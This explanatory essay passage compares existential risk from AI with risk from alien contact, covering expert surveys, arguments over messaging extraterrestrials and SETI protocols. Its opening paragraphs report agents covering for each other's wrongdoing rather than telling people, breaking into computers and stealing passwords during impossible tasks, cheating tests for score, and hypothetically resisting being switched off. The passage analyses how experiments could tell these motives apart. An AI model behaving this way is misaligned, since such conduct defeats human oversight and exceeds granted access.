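Agents often helped others when it did nothing for their own task, so "trying to complete the assignment" is at best an incomplete description of their behavior. It also fits less well with the finding that agents almost never considered telling a person when they saw evidence of wrongdoing by other agents. Neither behavior requires hostility. Training in teamwork could explain the first, and the lack of an obvious way to report could partly explain the second. But a group whose members habitually side with each other could act as a rival even if no member decided to.

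The argument about rival forms of life doesn't depend on hostility, because a system could seek computing power and freedom from interference as means to other goals. Which reading is correct matters more for deciding what to do next. If impossible tasks and badly designed tests caused the behaviour, developers could remove much of it by setting solvable tasks and rewarding agents for admitting failure. But those changes might only teach a model with a lasting aim of its own to wait before acting on it.

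Better experiments could distinguish rivalry from cheating for a higher score. Researchers could give identical agents either solvable or impossible tasks and compare how often they break out. They could also test whether agents give up stolen passwords and computers once they have passed, and whether one model seeks the same things across unrelated assignments. An agent that sacrificed its score to avoid being switched off would be much stronger evidence of rivalry than one that cheated to raise its score.

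Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a lasting aim of its own. If the model is equally likely to break into a computer during an impossible task whether or not it has such an aim, seeing a break-in leaves that estimate at 10 per cent. Now suppose the chance that the model keeps seizing computers after it passes its test is 60 per cent if it has such an aim and 5 per cent if it doesn't. If it keeps going, the estimate should rise to 57 per cent. If it stops, the estimate should fall to about 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why watching the model after the task is over would reveal more than seeing another break-in during the task.

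The history of the model's training would help too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that outside investigators find out whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse. The July investigation covered none of these questions. Experiments alone may not settle them, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Investigators would also need records of what agents do in ordinary work.

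## Expert estimates and the dispute over sending messages

Experiments on AI systems can't yet show how likely machines are to destroy humanity, and nobody can experiment on aliens, so researchers have asked experts for their judgement. The estimates aren't directly comparable because the researchers asked different questions.

### Estimates for aliens

The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked with Sandberg and Drexler on the Fermi paradox, reviews the main threats to humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). He gives conflict with a spacefaring alien civilization only a few sentences, calling it very difficult to rule out but widely regarded as "extremely unlikely", though more plausible over the extremely long term. He thinks an alien visit to Earth is probably the least likely danger and the one people could do least about. He would like more public discussion before anyone sends powerful signals,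 and thinks even listening could be dangerous because a message might be a trap. He considers these dangers small, but poorly understood and not yet well managed.

Ord gave no estimate of the risk from aliens, though he estimated other existential risks over the next century, including 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, sort the dangers by three possible answers to the Fermi paradox.

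| Where the aliens are | Main dangers |
|---|---|
| Nowhere within view | Whatever stopped other civilizations may stop humanity too |
| Somewhere, but unobserved | Expanding machines, harmful messages, weapons from neighbours, and machines left behind by dead civilizations |
| Already here | Dormant probes, or the owners of a computer simulation in which people live |

They think the popular fears, an invasion and an attack provoked by a message from Earth, are minuscule risks. The three risks they rank highest are that no aliens exist, that people run a harmful program received from space, and that humanity lives in an alien simulation.

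The first of these relies on the idea that an empty sky makes a future Great Filter more likely, and does not involve danger from aliens. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Katja Grace for this idea. Her argument uses the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. On one, an obstacle in the past lets a single civilization reach our stage. On the other, 1,000 civilizations reach our stage and then perish. The rule makes the second hypothesis 1,000 times as likely as the first. Many philosophers distrust the rule because it would also make people nearly certain, before looking at any evidence, that the universe is enormously crowded. Sandberg and colleagues found that, without the rule, the empty sky is mostly evidence for an obstacle in the past.

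Turchin and Denkenberger offer only a few rough odds. They put the chance that aliens arrive in this century at about 1 in 40 million. This figure assumes exactly one arrival, equally likely to fall in any of the roughly 40 million centuries of Earth's history. It doesn't account for the chance that aliens never come, or the chance that they attack if they do.

They also consider a wave of machines expanding at half the speed of light from a civilization a billion light years away, and give a chance of 2 in a million that it would arrive during the 1,000 years humanity might need to build its defences. But the wave would take 2 billion years to reach us. If it were equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the chance would be 1 in 2 million, a quarter of their figure.

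Surveys of scientists concern whether aliens exist, not whether they are dangerous. In early 2024, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues asked astrobiologists whether they agreed that three kinds of life were likely to exist somewhere beyond Earth, and published the results in 2025 in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*. Of the 521 who answered the first question, 86.6 per cent agreed that basic life was likely. In separate surveys, 67.4 per cent agreed about organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria, and 58.2 per cent agreed about beings at least as intelligent as humans. Only 10.2 per cent disagreed about intelligent life, and almost a third were neutral.

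The 58.2 per cent figure is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, not the probability that it is true. They might all have put the chance at 55 per cent, or at 99. The statement also covered the whole universe, most of which is too far away to matter to anyone on Earth. Vickers and colleagues warn that a consensus shouldn't inspire high confidence when the evidence behind it is limited. Caballero's count of hostile civilizations is too weak as evidence to add anything to these surveys.

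### Estimates for machines

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10 per cent responded, and the analysis included 1,580 people.

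*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reproduces a survey question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The average was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very large numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

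Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was 5 per cent for the general question but 10 per cent for a version that specified people's inability to control AI as the cause. A catastrophe with one specified cause can't be more probable than a catastrophe with any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so they didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the wording apparently influenced their answers.

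The 2024 round had a similar problem with dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098.

The low response rate adds uncertainty. If, hypothetically, the researchers who didn't respond would have given an average of 5 per cent, the average for everyone invited would be about 6 per cent instead of 18. The non-respondents might instead have been more worried than those who answered. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew on. The answers also date from well before the attack on Hugging Face.

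Some current and former employees of those companies have given higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges they are not a representative sample.

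Forecasters with no stake in AI have usually been less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They exchanged arguments for several months and earned rewards for persuading each other. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes at about 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 25,000.

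Individual estimates varied much more widely than the medians suggest. Excluding the few answers of zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates for AI ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent. Superforecasters also built their records mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. On one such question, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems did it in July 2025. This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters about the pace of AI, though they could underestimate its progress and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

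*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their headline answer matches the researchers' latest median, but it adds little independent evidence because the models learned from human writing, which includes earlier surveys and the debate around them.

### Why the two sets of numbers can't be divided

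The AI Impacts median and Turchin and Denkenberger's odds of an alien arrival concern different events over different periods, so their ratio of about 4 million does not show how much more dangerous machines are than aliens.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, median | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | No deadline | 10% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | A century | 10% |
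| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction from AI | Until 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction from AI | Until 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, both groups | Extinction from natural causes | Until 2100 | 0.004% |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Aliens arrive in this century, given one arrival in Earth's history | A century | 1 in 40 million |

A humanity that had survived but lost control of its future, as gorillas have, would count in the first row but not in the third, because disempowerment is not extinction. Estimates are higher still when the definition is looser. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, but a financial loss of 100 billion dollars could count as catastrophic even if no one died.

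The evidence also differs, because AI researchers can study existing systems, though not future ones, while nobody has any experience of alien behaviour. A very small estimate of the risk from aliens can therefore be no more reliable than the argument that produced it. Ord made this point in 2010 with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning behind the 1 in 40 million estimate is badly mistaken, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone contributes a risk of one in a million, which is 40 times the original estimate.

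Comparisons within the tournament are more reliable, because the same groups used the same definition and deadline. AI experts rated extinction from AI about 750 times as likely as extinction from natural causes, and superforecasters about 95 times. But natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, have left a long geological record. The tournament had no separate question about aliens.

### How contact might help or harm

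In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman list possible outcomes of contact without estimating how likely each one is. They divide the outcomes into beneficial, neutral and harmful, and they count any effect on humanity as contact, even if the two sides never meet.

They think just learning that aliens exist would be a benefit because it would answer an old and important question, though people might also fight over how to respond. Friendly aliens might teach science or explain how to avoid disasters. If aliens attacked and failed, humanity could still gain by studying the technology they left behind.

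Contact would be neutral if the aliens went unnoticed or were too strange to learn from. It might also be roughly neutral if it brought as much trouble as benefit. For example, stranded aliens might need expensive help and have little to offer in return.

Aliens might harm people deliberately for selfish reasons, such as wanting Earth's resources, but unselfish aliens might do so too. Baum and colleagues call a civilization universalist if it values something, such as life or happiness, equally wherever it occurs. A universalist civilization that wanted as many living beings as possible might destroy humanity if it could support more life with the same resources. Another might value all civilizations, see how many species humans have wiped out, and attack early to protect its neighbours. Kuusela and Roy's simulation, in which civilizations attacked less when they gave some weight to others'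 lives, does not include this possibility.

Other harms require no hostile intent. Visitors could bring a disease or an invasive species, or crush people by accident, as a builder might crush an anthill. They might lose control of an AI or self-replicating probes. A well-meant description of alien biology might help someone on Earth make a weapon. Contact could also demoralise people so badly that their societies collapsed.

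Baum and colleagues think aliens are less likely to attack for resources than many people fear. They suspect that exponential growth can't continue across a galaxy, which would explain why nobody has filled it. If so, the civilizations that last should be those that use resources sustainably. Hanson's model offers another explanation for the silence. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a civilization that expands as fast as it sustainably can and takes whatever lies in its path would be an exception.

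Most of the contact scenarios that Baum and colleagues list are harmful, but they warn that this doesn't make harm more likely, since one can always split a scenario into several. They estimate neither the probability of any outcome nor how good or bad it would be, so the list can't settle whether contact is worth seeking. It does support some easy precautions. Baum and colleagues advise leaving details of human biology out of messages, because an enemy could use them to design a weapon, and suggest starting with simple mathematics.

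### The case against sending messages

People have sent deliberate messages since at least 1974, when the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico transmitted a short pictorial message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. It showed a human figure and the structure of DNA, which are the kind of details Baum and colleagues would leave out. The British astronomer Martin Ryle objected that announcing Earth's position might invite an attack.

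Hawking's comparison with Columbus made the objection famous. He wanted people to listen for aliens without answering them, and in 2015 he helped launch Breakthrough Listen.

Brin's objection to sending messages doesn't assume that aliens are hostile. Nobody can recall a radio signal, so a mistake would be permanent, and the senders would have risked everyone else's lives. He also rejects the claim that Earth has already revealed itself, because a focused beam can be far brighter than ordinary radio leakage. Rather than permanent silence, he wants a broad discussion first, with historians and biologists as well as astronomers.

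In February 2015, Brin, Elon Musk and more than twenty others signed a similar statement. They wrote that nobody can predict whether aliens would be benign or hostile, and that a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion must take place before anyone transmits. They objected to leaving the decision to a few people who happened to have powerful equipment.

### The case for sending them

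The best-known defender of messaging is the psychologist Douglas Vakoch, who founded METI International in 2015. In 2017 the organisation helped send a message to a star about 12 light years away. A reply could arrive in the early 2040s at the earliest.

Vakoch argues that any civilization able to travel between stars and attack Earth could already pick up its accidental signals, so a deliberate message would add little danger. The Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev similarly argued that planetary radar beams were more likely to attract attention than the few messages people had sent. Vakoch adds that if every civilization listens and none transmits, nobody will hear anything. Aliens might also know about Earth but wait for a sign that people want to talk, in which case silence could deprive humanity of help it badly needed.

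The claim that Earth is already detectable is only partly right, since the signs of life in its atmosphere have travelled much farther than its radio signals. Vakoch assumes that a civilization with dangerous weapons would also have very sensitive receivers and would have pointed them at Earth. This is plausible for aliens a million years ahead of us, but less so for Korhonen's more limited attacker, which can build one fast spacecraft but can't watch every star.

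Turchin and Denkenberger agree with Vakoch about the danger of sending messages, but for different reasons. They expect humanity to have an advanced AI to defend it before its signals travel more than a few hundred light years. Any neighbour that close and able to attack would probably have visited long ago. They think listening is riskier, because a harmful message could come from up to a billion light years away, a region with perhaps 10 billion times as many stars. But this comparison is based only on the number of possible senders. For a message to do harm, it must also be intelligible, and someone must run the program it carries.

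Critics see a tension in the case for messaging. A message can add little danger if aliens have already noticed Earth, but then it may also add little benefit, whereas it adds both if they haven't. Vakoch can answer that a message might persuade a silent observer to reply. It might also prompt a hostile observer to act, though a civilization that wanted to destroy humanity would hardly need a message to do so.

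### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on the added chance of detection. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a helpful civilization is within range of a message, and a 0.01 per cent chance that a hostile one is. Suppose also that contact with the helpful one counts as a gain of 1,000, and destruction by the hostile one as a loss of 1,000,000.

If the message raises each civilization's chance of noticing Earth by 10 percentage points, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 10, so sending the message does more expected harm than good.

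Now suppose the hostile civilization would almost certainly have noticed Earth anyway, so the message raises its chance of noticing by only 0.5 percentage points. The expected loss falls to 0.5. If the gain is still 1, it now exceeds the expected loss, and sending the message is worthwhile. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the message raises the chance of noticing by 1 percentage point.

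However, if the message adds only 0.5 points for the helpful civilization too, the gain falls to 0.05 and sending is a bad bet again. Vakoch therefore needs to show both that Earth is already easy to detect and that helpful aliens are more likely than hostile ones to respond because of the message. This is why the idea that helpful aliens are waiting for an invitation matters so much to his case.

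The result depends just as much on the value placed on survival. Counting all the generations that extinction would prevent might make the loss 1,000 times larger. With a gain of 1, sending would then be worthwhile only if it raised the hostile civilization's chance of noticing Earth by less than 0.001 percentage points, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.

### Does any rule bind senders?

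The main international guidelines are the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). The academy first adopted such principles in 1989, revised them in 2010 and issued the current version on 1 June 2026. Under these principles, scientists who find a possible signal should first try to confirm it, preferably with help from other organisations using different instruments. Once they are satisfied, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General.

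The declaration calls for no reply until international consultations, through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, have considered whether to respond and what to say. The procedure for these consultations doesn't exist yet, and the declaration leaves it to a separate agreement. A footnote excludes messages sent before any confirmed detection, which are the kind people send.

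Even the rule about replies is voluntary, and the academy, a non-governmental organisation, has no power to punish anyone. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) explain in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the group revising the principles decided against asking institutions or individuals to sign them, preferring to treat them as a responsibility shared by the whole field. Michael Garrett, who proposed AI as the Great Filter, chairs the academy's SETI committee.

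The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026), a press release, describes replying as a decision that belongs to all of humanity. It also reports that the revision involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. But Garrett and colleagues report that they invited comments from more than 350 people in August 2025 and received 30 responses to the main form.

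The principles also do little about the danger that Turchin and Denkenberger rank so highly. The principles still require full disclosure, which would let anyone try to run an alien program. Publication would probably also reveal where the signal came from, and anyone with a large enough transmitter could answer it.

In 1995, members of the academy drafted a separate declaration on sending communications, which the academy presented to the UN's committee on outer space in 2000, but it never became a binding agreement. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for the space activities of their citizens and companies, but it doesn't mention messages to aliens, and lawyers could dispute whether a transmission from the ground is a space activity. National regulators license radio transmitters mainly to prevent interference. A sender may therefore need permission to use a frequency,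 but no international body has to approve the decision to contact another civilization.

This gap matters because a single group can send a message without the others' agreement. Suppose 20 groups could each transmit, sending would be a mistake, and each group had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one would send is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, and suggest that each group should give weight to the others' reluctance. Requiring every country's agreement would risk the opposite mistake, because one government could prevent transmission forever, even if nearly everyone else had good reason to think it safe.

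A binding rule would also have to deal with planetary radar. Exempting it would allow some of Earth's most conspicuous beams to continue, but banning it would deprive astronomers of one of their best tools for tracking asteroids that might hit Earth.
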